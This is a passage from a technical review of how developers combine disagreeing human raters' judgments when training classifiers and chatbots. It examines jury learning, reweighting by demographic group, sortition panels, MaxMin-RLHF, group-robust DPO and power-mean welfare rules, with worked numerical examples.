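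Shared misunderstandings and coordinated campaigns also produce patterns. Harvey and colleagues advise finding the source of a disagreement before trying to fix it. If the instructions are unclear, the remedy is to rewrite them, and if the item lacks necessary information, raters need a way to say so. Neither problem justifies removing a rater or protecting a minority view.

### When dissent is usually an error

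Dissent is usually a mistake when the correct answer doesn't depend on the raters' opinions. A tin of soup, for example, belongs in one price category. Dawid–Skene is a sensible choice for such tasks. Maximin is a bad one because it would shift the model towards the raters who were wrong most often. The same is true when raters apply a clear written policy, even if they dislike it.

Nothing comparable settles questions of offence or harm, and many tasks are in between. Harvey and colleagues note that even judging a person's skin tone from a photograph is subjective, and the question about Malaysia's independence is factual but has two defensible answers.

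A developer who uses maximin on subjective tasks could require some sign that the rater meant a dissenting label before using it to determine who is worst-off, such as the rater repeating the label, giving an intelligible reason for it, or objecting to the same items as another rater. This requirement would filter out many accidental labels and some spam, but few labels from raters determined to lie. It would also be hardest on the smallest groups, because a group's only rater in the pool has nobody else to confirm the pattern.

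## Setting the mix of groups whose judgments decide

Even after a developer removes careless labels, the make-up of the rater pool affects the result. In one widely used dataset, five people rated each of 107,620 social media comments for toxicity, and on average 74% of a comment's raters were White. A classifier trained on all of these ratings gives White raters about three quarters of the influence, although nobody chose that share. With some methods, the developer leaves such a pool as it is and specifies which groups' judgments should count, and in what proportion.

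### How jury learning works

Gordon and colleagues built jury learning on this dataset in 2022. The developer designs a jury, with twelve seats by default, by describing who should fill each seat, such as a Black woman or a conservative. The program then follows four steps:

1. Predict how every rater in the dataset would rate the new comment.
2. Draw raters at random to fill the seats as described, and average their predicted ratings.
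3. Repeat the draw many times (100 in the experiments).
4. Report the median of these averages as the verdict, and show how much the juries varied.

Jurors rate each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and a comment counts as toxic if its average rating is 1 or more. A comment that three jurors rate 4 and the other nine rate 0 therefore counts as toxic, though it would not under a majority vote.

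The prediction step works like a film recommendation service. A language model turns the comment into a list of numbers, and the program combines these with numbers it has learned for each rater and for the groups the rater belongs to. Most raters labelled only about 20 comments, so the program fills the gaps with data from other members of their groups. The rater's individual numbers represent how that person differs from the group.

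Taking the median limits the effect of unlucky draws and badly predicted jurors, but it can also shift the result. Suppose the jury for the ten-rater example has two seats for each group. Both jurors from group A say "safe". Group B has three possible pairs of jurors. One pair contains both dissenters and the other two contain one each, so the share of jurors who say "harmful" is 0.5 in a third of juries and 0.25 in the rest. The average over all juries is 1/3, the same as with equal group weight, but the median is only 0.25. Larger juries drawn from larger pools would reduce this difference.

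The allocation of seats can also depend on the comment, so that women get more seats when a comment is about women. The program can search for the smallest change in the seats that would reverse a verdict. If moving one seat is enough, the developer knows that the verdict depends heavily on the mix.

Gordon and colleagues tested the predictions on 5,000 new comments. The predictions differed from raters' actual ratings by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a conventional classifier that gives one answer per comment. A version given raters' groups but not their individual records had an average error of 0.81, so group membership alone gave about a third of the improvement. The error fell most for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65.

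### The juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues then showed 18 moderators of Discord and Reddit communities some sample comments and asked them to design a jury for an imaginary platform. They analysed 16 of the juries because two moderators had misunderstood one of the options. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people found among the raters of the average comment. Non-White jurors must have held about three quarters of the seats, well above their share of the US population.

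Jury learning's average prediction error for the jurors whom the moderators chose was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the conventional classifier. The classifier's error for raters in general was 0.90, so it was less accurate for the chosen jurors than for the whole pool. Jury learning was about equally accurate for both.

The juries also switched an average of 13.6% of the classifications between toxic and non-toxic. This figure is harder to interpret, because the juries and the conventional classifier used different prediction methods, and some verdicts might have changed even with the original mix of raters. Running a 74% White jury through the same program would have shown how much the mix itself mattered. As one would expect, raters disagreed more about the comments whose verdict changed. Two random raters disagreed about those comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the others.

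The language models in this experiment are long out of date. Later work has mostly replaced the hand-picked jury with a rule that sets the mix, for example according to the group a comment targets or the make-up of a population. Researchers have also tested whether demographic groups are a good guide to people's judgments.

### Giving weight to the people a text targets

Ten of the 16 moderators prioritised groups that the sample comments attacked. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) defend this choice in *When the Majority is Wrong*, arguing that members of a group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement harms it, because they would suffer the harm and are likely to know the context. They also point out that someone who picks a jury by hand may not recognise which group a comment targets, or may choose jurors who share their own views.

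Their program therefore identifies the target itself. One language model lists the groups that the comment may harm. Another predicts a rater's rating from the comment, the rater's demographic traits, and the rater's answers to a short survey about online content. The program then looks up the raters who belong to the targeted groups and predicts their ratings. Fleisig and colleagues used the same comments as Gordon and colleagues, and compared their own program with a model that was given only the text. The table shows the average errors for members of the targeted group.

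| What the program predicts | Text only | With information about raters |
|---|---|---|
| One member's rating | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| The members' average rating | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| The average rating, when members found the comment offensive | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| How much the members' ratings vary | 1.69 | 1.22 |

The program's weak step is identifying which groups a comment targets. On 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, it named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time. It most often missed groups defined by race. When it misses a group entirely, that group's members get no special attention on a comment about them.

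The program predicts what the targeted group would think but doesn't determine how much that should count. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using it to flag comments for human moderators when the targeted group seems to disagree with the majority. A developer who let the targeted group decide outright would need another rule for posts that set groups against each other, such as one that accuses members of one religion of attacking members of another. Letting the targeted group decide would also differ from maximin, because the group a comment targets may not be the group whose judgments the model matches least well.

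### Correcting an unbalanced pool

A developer can change the mix without predicting anyone's judgments, by giving more weight to labels from groups that are scarce in the pool. Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation*, give the formula. If *N* people rate an item and *N*₉ of them belong to group *g*, each label from that group gets the weight

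*w*₉ = *p*₉ × *N* / *N*₉

where *p*₉ is the share of influence the group should have. With equal shares for the two groups, this is the same as equal group weight, which gave 1/3 in the ten-rater example. But suppose group B makes up 10% of the population, and the developer wants the mix to match. Each rater in A then gets a weight of 1.29 and each rater in B gets 0.33, and the share of "harmful" falls to 0.07, below the 0.20 of the unweighted labels. Correcting a pool can therefore reduce a minority's influence, if the minority is more common among the raters than in the population.

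Ueda and colleagues prove that the weighted result is correct on average for any mix of raters, because each rater's weight is inversely proportional to the number of raters from their group. The proof assumes that a group's raters are a random sample of its opinions. Crowdworkers from a group may differ from the rest of it, and weighting cannot correct for that. The result can also be very noisy. If only one of ten raters belongs to group B, equal shares give that person a weight of 5, and one mistaken rating from them moves the target by 0.5. If nobody from B rates the item, the formula has no ratings to weight for that group.

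To test the method, the researchers used answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a driverless car should save in an emergency. They looked at choices between male and female characters, but even on these they found no difference between men's and women's answers, so they had to alter the labels to create one. After they removed half of the women's labels, the weighted vote came closer to the balanced result than any other method they tried, which confirms that the arithmetic works.

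In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) tried giving demographic groups equal weight in training. They showed people pairs of similar comments about different groups and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one and keep the other. They then trained a separate classifier on each demographic group's answers and let the classifiers vote. For 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, this vote predicted answers significantly better than a single classifier trained on everyone's answers, and it was significantly worse for none.

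Groups with as many as 377 raters also gained, so the benefit was not limited to small groups. Combining several classifiers usually improves accuracy anyway, so a fairer comparison would combine classifiers trained on random sets of raters. A group's own classifier was often no better than the others at predicting that group's answers. The classifier trained on women's answers predicted women's answers correctly 62.0% of the time, and the one trained on men's answers did so 62.7% of the time. For lack of other data, this part of the experiment also used raters' guesses about what the average American would think, not their own opinions.

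### Panels chosen by lottery

For chatbots, the closest successor to jury learning is modeled on citizens' assemblies, which choose members by lottery within quotas so that they resemble the population. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied this method to PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies and the raters' backgrounds. They drew a panel of 145 raters to match US adults on seven traits, including age, religion and education, and trained models with DPO on the panel's preferences alone. In another version, they kept all 1,394 raters and weighted each by their chance of being drawn.

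Within the quotas, the lottery applies leximin to the raters' chances of selection, which guards against leaving a rater with almost no chance of a seat. The lottery doesn't depend on how well the trained model matches anyone's judgments, so a rater can have a good chance of a seat and still be outvoted on every question.

Sana and colleagues tested the models on 3,000 questions based on a list of principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on. For a model with 8 billion parameters, GPT-5.2 ranked the panel version's answers above those of a version trained on all raters 61.8% of the time, but ranked the weighted version's answers above that same baseline only 52.0% of the time.

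The gap between the researchers' two versions makes it less certain that, as they conclude, representative raters produce models closer to the public's values. Averaged over many lotteries, the panel version would have the same training objective as the weighted version, so representativeness can't explain why one did so much better. The researchers used a single panel, which may have been a lucky draw. They also gave every version the same number of training steps, so the panel version was trained on each comparison about 20 times instead of twice, although the ranking of the versions stayed the same when they shortened the panel version's training. The panel resembled US adults on paper, but only 56 of its 145 members came from the US part of the dataset.

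### Do groups stand for views?

Seats, quotas and group weights are all based on the assumption that a person's group helps predict their judgments. Ali and colleagues found only modest group differences in ratings of chatbot replies, and more recent studies have tested the assumption directly.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to predict individual labels on five tasks, including offensiveness, politeness and the safety of chatbot replies. They used 147,297 labels from 2,614 raters in the United States. When the training data included other labels from the same rater, adding the rater's age, gender, race and education to the input improved predictions slightly. An identification number for each rater helped much more, and combining it with the traits brought no further improvement. For raters who were not in the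 training data, the traits made almost no difference.

Orlikowski and colleagues then worked out why the traits had seemed to help. The gains came mainly from raters whose combination of traits was unique. Their descriptions identified them as individuals, so the model could learn their habits without learning anything about their groups. For common combinations, the model showed no consistent improvement.

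This may also explain some of the improvement that Fleisig and colleagues found in 2023. In their data, fewer than 9% of the combinations of traits and survey answers belonged to more than one rater, so a full description nearly identified the person. They also found that knowing whether a rater thinks toxic posts are a problem was about as helpful as knowing the rater's race, which suggests that information beyond demographic traits is useful too.

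*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) covers three datasets of offensive or unsafe text. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same item, and on DICES the maximum was 1.7%. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

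When Wang and colleagues gave language models a rater's traits and asked them to reason about how those traits affect judgments, accuracy in predicting individuals stayed at about 59%. But the squared error in predicting a group's average judgment fell from 0.263 to 0.235, and the error for the average of all raters fell from 0.191 to 0.128. Averaging over *n* people divides the variance from personal quirks by *n* but preserves any tendency the whole group shares. A trait can therefore help to predict a group's average judgment even if it is nearly useless for predicting one person's.

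Some of the gain has a simpler cause, which is that the models overestimated agreement less. Without information about raters, they predicted near-unanimous acceptance, with fewer than 10% of people offended, for 37.1% of items, when the true figure was 16.8%. Reasoning about a particular rater lowered the models' figure to 25.6%, perhaps just because it led them to account for differences between people.

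Wang and colleagues also show that a group's usual tendency may not hold for a particular text. Raters in Japan called fewer texts offensive than others did overall, but a text about a sensitive part of history could reverse this. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, find that demographic traits help mostly on comments that divide people. In the best of four set-ups, real traits raised a classifier's ROC AUC from 64.7 to 66.0 out of 100, while randomly shuffled traits lowered it slightly. In the other three, the gain was less than 0.2 points. They suggest using traits only when a model is unsure from the text alone.

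### What divided groups mean for seats

The small differences that Wang and colleagues found can still decide a verdict. With two groups, the gap between same-group and cross-group agreement equals the square of the difference between the shares of each group that call a comment offensive, so a gap of 3.1 points corresponds to a difference of about 18 points. If raters are evenly divided on a comment, 41% of one group and 59% of the other might call it offensive. A large jury from the first group would usually accept the comment, while a large jury from the second would usually reject it. But if 10% of one group and 28% of the other find a comment offensive, no mix of seats would produce a majority against it.

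With twelve seats, chance affects the verdict about as much as the mix does. A jury drawn entirely from the group in which 59% object would still fail to reach a majority for "offensive" 36% of the time. This is a good reason to draw many juries, as Gordon and colleagues do, and it suggests that one or two people can't reliably represent a group.

Giving seats to groups, like averaging by group, does little for people who disagree with most of their own group. Gordon and colleagues reduce this problem by predicting each person's judgment separately and showing where each juror stands within the group, but the final verdict is still a single number. A developer could instead give seats to people with different views. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), for example, clusters raters by their patterns of agreement with each other. Such clusters fit the labels better, but giving them seats loses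 some of the moral appeal of seats by group, because a cluster of people who enjoy cruel jokes has no obvious claim to one.

### Who picks the mix

In jury learning, the developer chooses the mix of groups on the jury. Gordon and colleagues consider this better than a mix that nobody chose, but they acknowledge that a developer could leave out a relevant group or put racists on the jury, and that a platform could blame the jury for decisions the platform made. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting the people affected challenge it, as lawyers in US courts can challenge the removal of a juror. A developer could also let a community agree on the mix.

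Whoever decided what to ask the raters about themselves had already limited the choice of groups. The moderators could choose jurors only by race, gender and politics. Gordon and colleagues also had to drop an average of 4% of their juror descriptions because the dataset had too few people with the requested combination of traits. Munir and colleagues found that labelling projects often reduce identity to two genders or a few broad racial categories, so the data may not identify a group that a jury is supposed to include. A lottery has the same limit. Sana and colleagues drew people at random, but they chose the United States as the population and seven traits as the quotas.

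These methods make the choice of mix explicit but don't determine which mix is right. Thirteen of the 16 moderators mentioned diversity, equal representation or fairness, but giving each race equal seats produces a very different jury from allocating seats in proportion to the population, and applying maximin would produce a third.

Suppose a 20-seat jury judges the reply from the ten-rater example. The jurors come from a larger pool in which, as in that example, nobody in group A calls the reply harmful and two thirds of group B do.

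| Jury | Seats for A | Seats for B | Average share who say "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the pool | 14 | 6 | 0.20 |
| Equal | 10 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Maximin | 5 | 15 | 0.50 |

Group B needs three quarters of the seats under maximin because a third of its own members vote with group A. If everyone in B had called the reply harmful, ten seats would have been enough. In general, let *a* and *b* be the shares of the two groups that say "harmful", with *a* below one half and *b* above it. If the developer measures absolute error, maximin gives group B this share of the seats:

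(1/2 − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

The formula can be oddly sensitive to small changes of opinion. If nobody in A objects to the reply and 51% of B do, B gets 98% of the seats. If 49% of B object, B gets none, because most members of both groups then accept the reply.

The maximin jury also changes from one reply to the next. For the second reply discussed earlier, which two thirds of group A and nobody in group B called harmful, group A would get the 15 seats. If one fixed jury had to judge both replies, the maximin choice would be ten seats each, with an average error of 0.44 for both groups. The seats come out equal only because the two replies mirror each other. With real data, the developer would have to work out the seats from the errors each group suffers across the whole dataset.

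## Training a model for the group it serves worst

With a jury, the developer fixes the mix of groups, and the verdicts follow from that mix. In maximin training, the developer instead sets the aim of serving the worst-served group as well as possible, and the training procedure adjusts how much each group's choices count. Most of the research concerns chatbots and starts from the reward model.

### What one reward model learns from pooled choices

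Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which dates from 1952. Under its formula, given earlier, a rater picks reply *y*₁ over *y*₂ with probability σ(*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂)), where *r* is a reply's reward. The rater picks a reply 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3.

If groups of raters have different rewards, no single *r* fits them all. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that a reward model fitted to everyone's choices learns an average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data:

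*p* = Σ *η*ᵤ *p*ᵤ

Here *η*ᵤ is the share of raters in group *u*, and *p*ᵤ is the probability that its members pick the first reply. In the ten-rater example, eight raters preferred the original reply to a more cautious one. Suppose group A has seven raters, group B has three, and both dissenters are in group B. Group A's probability of picking the original is then 1, group B's is 1/3, and the pooled model learns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.8. This is 0.2 away from group A's probability and 0.47 away from group B's.

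With two groups, the distance is always the difference between their probabilities multiplied by 1 − *η*ᵤ, so the smaller group is further from the result. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a similar bound for any number of groups. If *φ* stands for the parameters of the pooled reward model and *φ*ᵤ for those that describe group *u* alone, then

‖*φ* − *φ*ᵤ‖ ≥ *ε*(1 − *η*ᵤ) / 4*D*

*D* limits the size of the numbers that represent each reply. *ε* is the distance between the group's choices and those of some other group, minus the largest distance between that other group and any of the remaining groups, so it is large when the group's choices are unusual. The guaranteed mismatch therefore rises as a group's share of the data falls and as its preferences become more distinctive.

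Chakraborty and colleagues extend this bound to the trained chatbot and call the extension an impossibility result for training with a single reward model. But if two groups want different things, any single chatbot will serve at least one of them less well than a chatbot made for that group alone would. Maximin training can't remove this shortfall and can only change how it is divided between the groups.

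The pooled model doesn't maximise the average reward either, because averaging probabilities is different from averaging rewards. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people slightly prefer one reply and 30% strongly prefer another. Suppose the first group's rewards differ by 1 and the second group's by 5. The average difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so the second reply is better on average. But people choose the first reply with probability 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 = 0.51, so the reward model ranks it higher. Stronger dislike among the 30% wouldn't change this ranking, because they already choose the second reply almost every time.

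Aouad and colleagues propose fitting the reward model with a different penalty that depends only on whether the model ranks each pair as the rater did. In a test with simulated people, this reduced disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12% to 8%. Their proof assumes that people's rewards are spread symmetrically around the average, which isn't true in the 70/30 example. The new method would also choose the wrong reply there, because it follows the majority on each pair.

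### How MaxMin-RLHF works

The method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose keeps the groups' rewards separate until the last stage of training:

1. Sort the raters into groups. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The program assigns each rater to the reward model that makes the rater's choices most probable, refits each reward model to the choices of its own raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle.
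2. Score the chatbot's current replies with every group's reward model, and find the group with the lowest expected reward.
3. Adjust the chatbot to raise that group's reward, then return to step 2.

The whole procedure aims to find the chatbot *π* that maximises

minᵤ E[*r*ᵤ(*x*, *y*)] − *β* KL(*π*, *π*₀)

where *x* is a prompt, *y* is the chatbot's reply and *π*₀ is the model before this stage of training. The KL term measures how far the chatbot's replies have drifted from those of *π*₀, and *β* sets the penalty for drifting. Ordinary RLHF has the same penalty, which discourages the chatbot from producing strange text that happens to score well.

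Since the program groups raters by their choices, the developer doesn't need to know anyone's age or ethnicity, or assume that such traits predict judgments. But the program can't distinguish a cluster of people with an unusual view from a cluster who misread the instructions. Each cluster would get its own reward model, and training would try to raise whichever reward was lowest.

### Film reviews and simulated raters

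Chakraborty and colleagues first tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they trained to write film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the choices came from a group that preferred positive reviews and 20% from a group that preferred short ones. When trained with a single reward model, GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short. With MaxMin-RLHF, its reviews were both positive and short.

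This case is easy because the larger group hardly cared about length and the smaller group hardly cared about tone, so one review could satisfy both. Disputes over whether a reply is harmful are harder, because a gain for one side is often a loss for the other.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. When two groups had equal numbers of raters in the training data, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group had ten times as many raters as the other, it predicted 72% of the larger group's choices and 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing. After four rounds, the sorting step had placed every simulated rater in the correct group.

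The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B. It covers three pairs of groups, and the first number in each cell is for the group that was larger in the uneven data.

| Training method | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups 10 to 1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |
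| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

MaxMin-RLHF did much better for the smaller groups than a single reward model trained on uneven data. However, its training data contained equal numbers from both groups, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. MaxMin-RLHF scored higher than the middle row in all six cases, but by only 2.9 points on average. Each win rate comes from about 50 prompts, so its standard error is roughly seven points. Most of the difference between the top and bottom rows therefore seems to come from balanced data, and the experiment can't show how well MaxMin-RLHF works without it.

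### Giving more weight to groups with larger errors

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply maximin without a reward model. (Their method's initials are GRPO, but it is unrelated to the GRPO that Ali and colleagues compared with DPO.) It builds on DPO, whose penalty for each comparison is

−log σ(*β*[Δ(chosen reply) − Δ(rejected reply)])

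where Δ is how much training has raised the log-probability of a reply. Ordinary DPO minimises the average penalty over all comparisons. Ramesh and colleagues minimise the average penalty of whichever group has the highest.

Their program does this by giving each group a weight. After each comparison, it multiplies the weight of the group that supplied it by a factor that grows with the penalty, then rescales all the weights so they add up to 1. Groups the model keeps getting wrong gain weight and have more effect on later adjustments. The program also corrects for group size, so that a group doesn't lose weight just because it supplied fewer comparisons.

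The prompt names the group, so the model can learn to answer each group differently. This task is easier than the one in MaxMin-RLHF, where everyone gets the same chatbot, but it requires knowing which group each user belongs to.

Ramesh and colleagues tested a variant of the method on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with training on the average penalty, the variant lowered the penalty for the worst-served country and made penalties more equal across countries. If the paper's country numbers follow the order of its list, the model initially did worst on Egypt and Japan. Japan supplied the most data, so a model can serve a group badly even when the group isn't small.

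For each survey question, the researchers used a country's most popular answer as the chosen reply and another answer, picked at random, as the rejected one. This amounts to a majority vote within each country, so someone who disagreed with most of their compatriots had no more influence than under ordinary majority voting. The experiment therefore tests fairness only between countries.

Using the largest penalty also causes trouble when some groups are more divided than others. If a group's members split 50/50 on every comparison, its average penalty can't fall below 0.69, even if the model predicts the split perfectly. For a group that splits 90/10, the minimum is 0.33. The program would therefore keep giving weight to the divided group after the model had learned everything it could about that group's preferences. Careless raters also produce splits like these, so a group with many careless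 raters could take weight that a badly served group needs. The targeted sampling of Mehrotra and colleagues had a similar flaw.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method helps little when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. They also warn that focusing on the worst case can lower average performance, and they describe a version that allows the balance between worst-case and average performance to be adjusted.

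### When the worst-served group is also small

In the film-review experiment, the smaller group supplied 20% of the data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the experiment with smaller shares, down to 1%, and found that MaxMin-RLHF served the smaller group worse as its share fell. The group needed about 20% of the data before its results approached those of the majority.

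MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group, so it learns a group's preferences only from that group's choices. The error in its estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*ᵤ, where *N*ᵤ is the number of comparisons from the group. Out of 10,000 comparisons, a group with a 20% share supplies 2,000 and a group with a 1% share supplies 100, so the error is about 4.5 times as large for the smaller group. Training then optimizes the model for a reward that may barely reflect what the smaller group wants.

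Mukherjee and colleagues reduce this problem by assuming that groups care about the same features of a reply but weigh them differently. Most people might value accuracy, brevity and politeness, for example, but disagree about which matters most. The program learns the features from everyone's choices, then a short list of weights for each group. Group *u*'s parameters are *B* *w*ᵤ, where all groups share the matrix *B* and *w*ᵤ is the group's list of weights.

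They compared the two methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. In mathematics, the majority mostly wanted short answers and the minority mostly wanted answers that used guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score. A model trained on the true rewards would score 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, separate rewards | Mathematics, shared features |
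|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was very small. When the minority supplied 5% of the data, sharing doubled its score on mathematics, but once it supplied 15%, sharing did slightly worse on that task than separate reward models. A likely reason is that shared features limit what the program can learn about a group, which does more harm than good when the group has enough data of its own. The researchers also designed the groups to overlap, with both wanting some brevity in the reviews and some correctness in the mathematics. A minority that cares about something no other group does would gain less.

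Mukherjee and colleagues prove a bound in which the error for every group shrinks as the whole dataset grows. This bound seems too low for a very small group, because the group's weights *w*ᵤ must still be estimated from its own choices. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, analyse a similar model in which all groups supply the same number of comparisons. In their bound, part of the error depends only on how much data each group supplies, and sharing features clearly helps only if there are many more groups than features.

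A maximin objective is no substitute for collecting labels from minorities. Even with shared features, a minority with 1% of the data scored well below what it would have if the developer had known its preferences.

### Comparing one group's reward with another's

Finding the group with the lowest reward requires comparing rewards between groups, and raters' choices don't contain enough information for that. In the Bradley–Terry model, choices depend only on the difference between two replies' rewards. Adding 3 to all of a group's rewards therefore leaves every predicted choice the same, but it can change which group counts as worst-off.

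Suppose a chatbot can give either a blunt reply or a cautious one. Group A's rewards are 3 for the blunt reply and 1 for the cautious one, and group B's are 0 and 1. If the chatbot gives the blunt reply with probability *s*, A's expected reward is 1 + 2*s* and B's is 1 − *s*. B's expected reward is never higher than A's, so maximin maximizes B's by setting *s* to 0, and the chatbot is always cautious.

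Adding 3 to both of B's rewards wouldn't change the choices B's members make, but it would raise their expected reward to 4 − *s*. Group A would then have the lower reward for every *s* below 1, so maximin would make the chatbot always blunt. Adding any number *c* between 0 and 3 gives *s* = *c*/3, so the developer can get any mix of the two replies by choosing *c*. In practice, it may be that nobody chooses *c*, because fitting a reward model to choices doesn't determine it, and it can depend on accidents such as the model's starting values.

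Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and reply that their assumption about the form of the rewards makes comparisons between groups well defined. It does, but only because it sets the constants by mathematical convention, so equal rewards are not evidence that two groups are equally well served.

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, require every reward function to have the same expected value under some known base model. A group's reward then measures how much better or worse off the group is than it would be with that model. *Algorithmic Impact* similarly measures each person's welfare relative to choosing between two replies at random. In ordinary training with one reward model, some methods take the related step of subtracting the average reward from each score. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes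 this as a way to fix the free constant.

Another option is to measure how much worse off each group is than it would be with its favourite reply. The table shows the maximin result for the example under each convention.

| Convention | Group A's reward | Group B's reward | How often the chatbot is blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1 + 2*s* | 1 − *s* | never |
| 3 added to B's rewards | 1 + 2*s* | 4 − *s* | always |
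| Zero for a model that is blunt half the time | 2*s* − 1 | 0.5 − *s* | 50% |
| Zero for each group's favourite reply | 2*s* − 2 | −*s* | 67% |

When two groups want opposite things, using a base model as the zero point makes maximin preserve whatever that model already did, even if it was biased towards one group. If the base model were blunt 90% of the time, maximin would keep it at 90%, because any change would make one group worse off.

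The average is less sensitive to this problem. In the example, the average of the two groups' rewards rises with *s* whatever constants the developer adds, so it always favours the blunt reply. But it still requires the groups' rewards to be in the same units. Group A's rewards differ by 2 because 88% of its choices favour the blunt reply, and group B's differ by 1 because 73% of its choices favour the cautious one. A group whose members agree can have a larger difference in rewards than a more divided group whose members care more about the matter.

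Ramesh and colleagues avoid the unknown constants because DPO's penalty depends only on differences between rewards. As a result, they compare how well the model predicts each group's choices, not how well off each group is. Rawls avoided comparing people's satisfactions by comparing their income, rights and opportunities, but no such measure is available for a chatbot's replies.

### Between the average and the minimum

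Maximin and the average are two members of a family of rules called power means. If *v*₁ to *v*ₘ are the groups' expected rewards, the power mean with exponent *p* is

[(*v*₁ᵖ + … + *v*ₘᵖ) / *m*]^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the average reward, the rule that Harsanyi defended. As *p* falls, badly served groups count for more, and as *p* approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest reward. At *p* = 0 the formula is undefined, but its limit is the *m*th root of the product of the rewards. Economists call the rule that maximises this product Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash. According to *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025), power means are the only rules that satisfy several standard conditions, such as treating all groups alike and never giving a lower result when a group's reward rises.

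The following table compares three replies by their rewards for two groups.

| Reply | Group A | Group B | Average | Nash (square root of the product) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Y | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.24 | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

X has the highest average reward, Z is best under maximin, and Y, the compromise, has the highest Nash welfare. Nash welfare is the product of A's and B's rewards, so it depends on proportional changes. Moving from Z to Y raises A's reward by half and lowers B's by a quarter, so the product rises. Moving from Y to X also raises A's reward by half but lowers B's by two thirds, so the product falls.

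In this example, the best reply changes from X to Y when *p* drops below about 0.7, and from Y to Z when it drops below −1. Kim and colleagues note that a small change in *p* can lead to a very different policy, and that decision-makers may have no good way to choose *p*. They suggest computing a small set of policies such that, for any *p*, at least one is nearly optimal, and showing what each would do for the people affected. In one example, a public health programme, three policies were enough to guarantee at least 60% of the best possible result for every *p*. A developer could do the same with several versions of a chatbot.

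Nash welfare requires positive rewards, and adding the same constant to every reward can change which option it selects, which can't happen with the average or maximin. If every reward in the table were higher by 10, the products for X, Y and Z would be 209, 208 and 196, so X would be selected. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to keep rewards positive, and acknowledge that a different constant could lead to a different policy. However, Nash welfare doesn't require the groups' rewards to be in the same units. Doubling all of group B's rewards, for example, would double all three products and leave their ranking unchanged.

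Zhong and colleagues use a simpler example to argue for keeping groups separate. Half of the population assigns three replies rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half assigns them 0, 1/2 and 1. Every comparison in the pooled data is a tie, so a single reward model can't identify the middle reply as a compromise. Nash welfare and maximin both choose it, because it is the only reply that gives both halves a reward above zero. But they single it out only if the model must always give the same reply. A model that gave the two extreme replies equally often would also give each half an expected reward of 1/2, and both rules would score it the same as the compromise.

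### How far pooled training falls short

According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, pooled RLHF affects people's welfare, on average, as if the model answered each question by drawing a rater at random and following that rater's choice. This holds if people's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of the replies, and if users ask the same kinds of questions that raters saw. A group that supplied a tenth of the labels for every question would then in effect decide a tenth of the answers.

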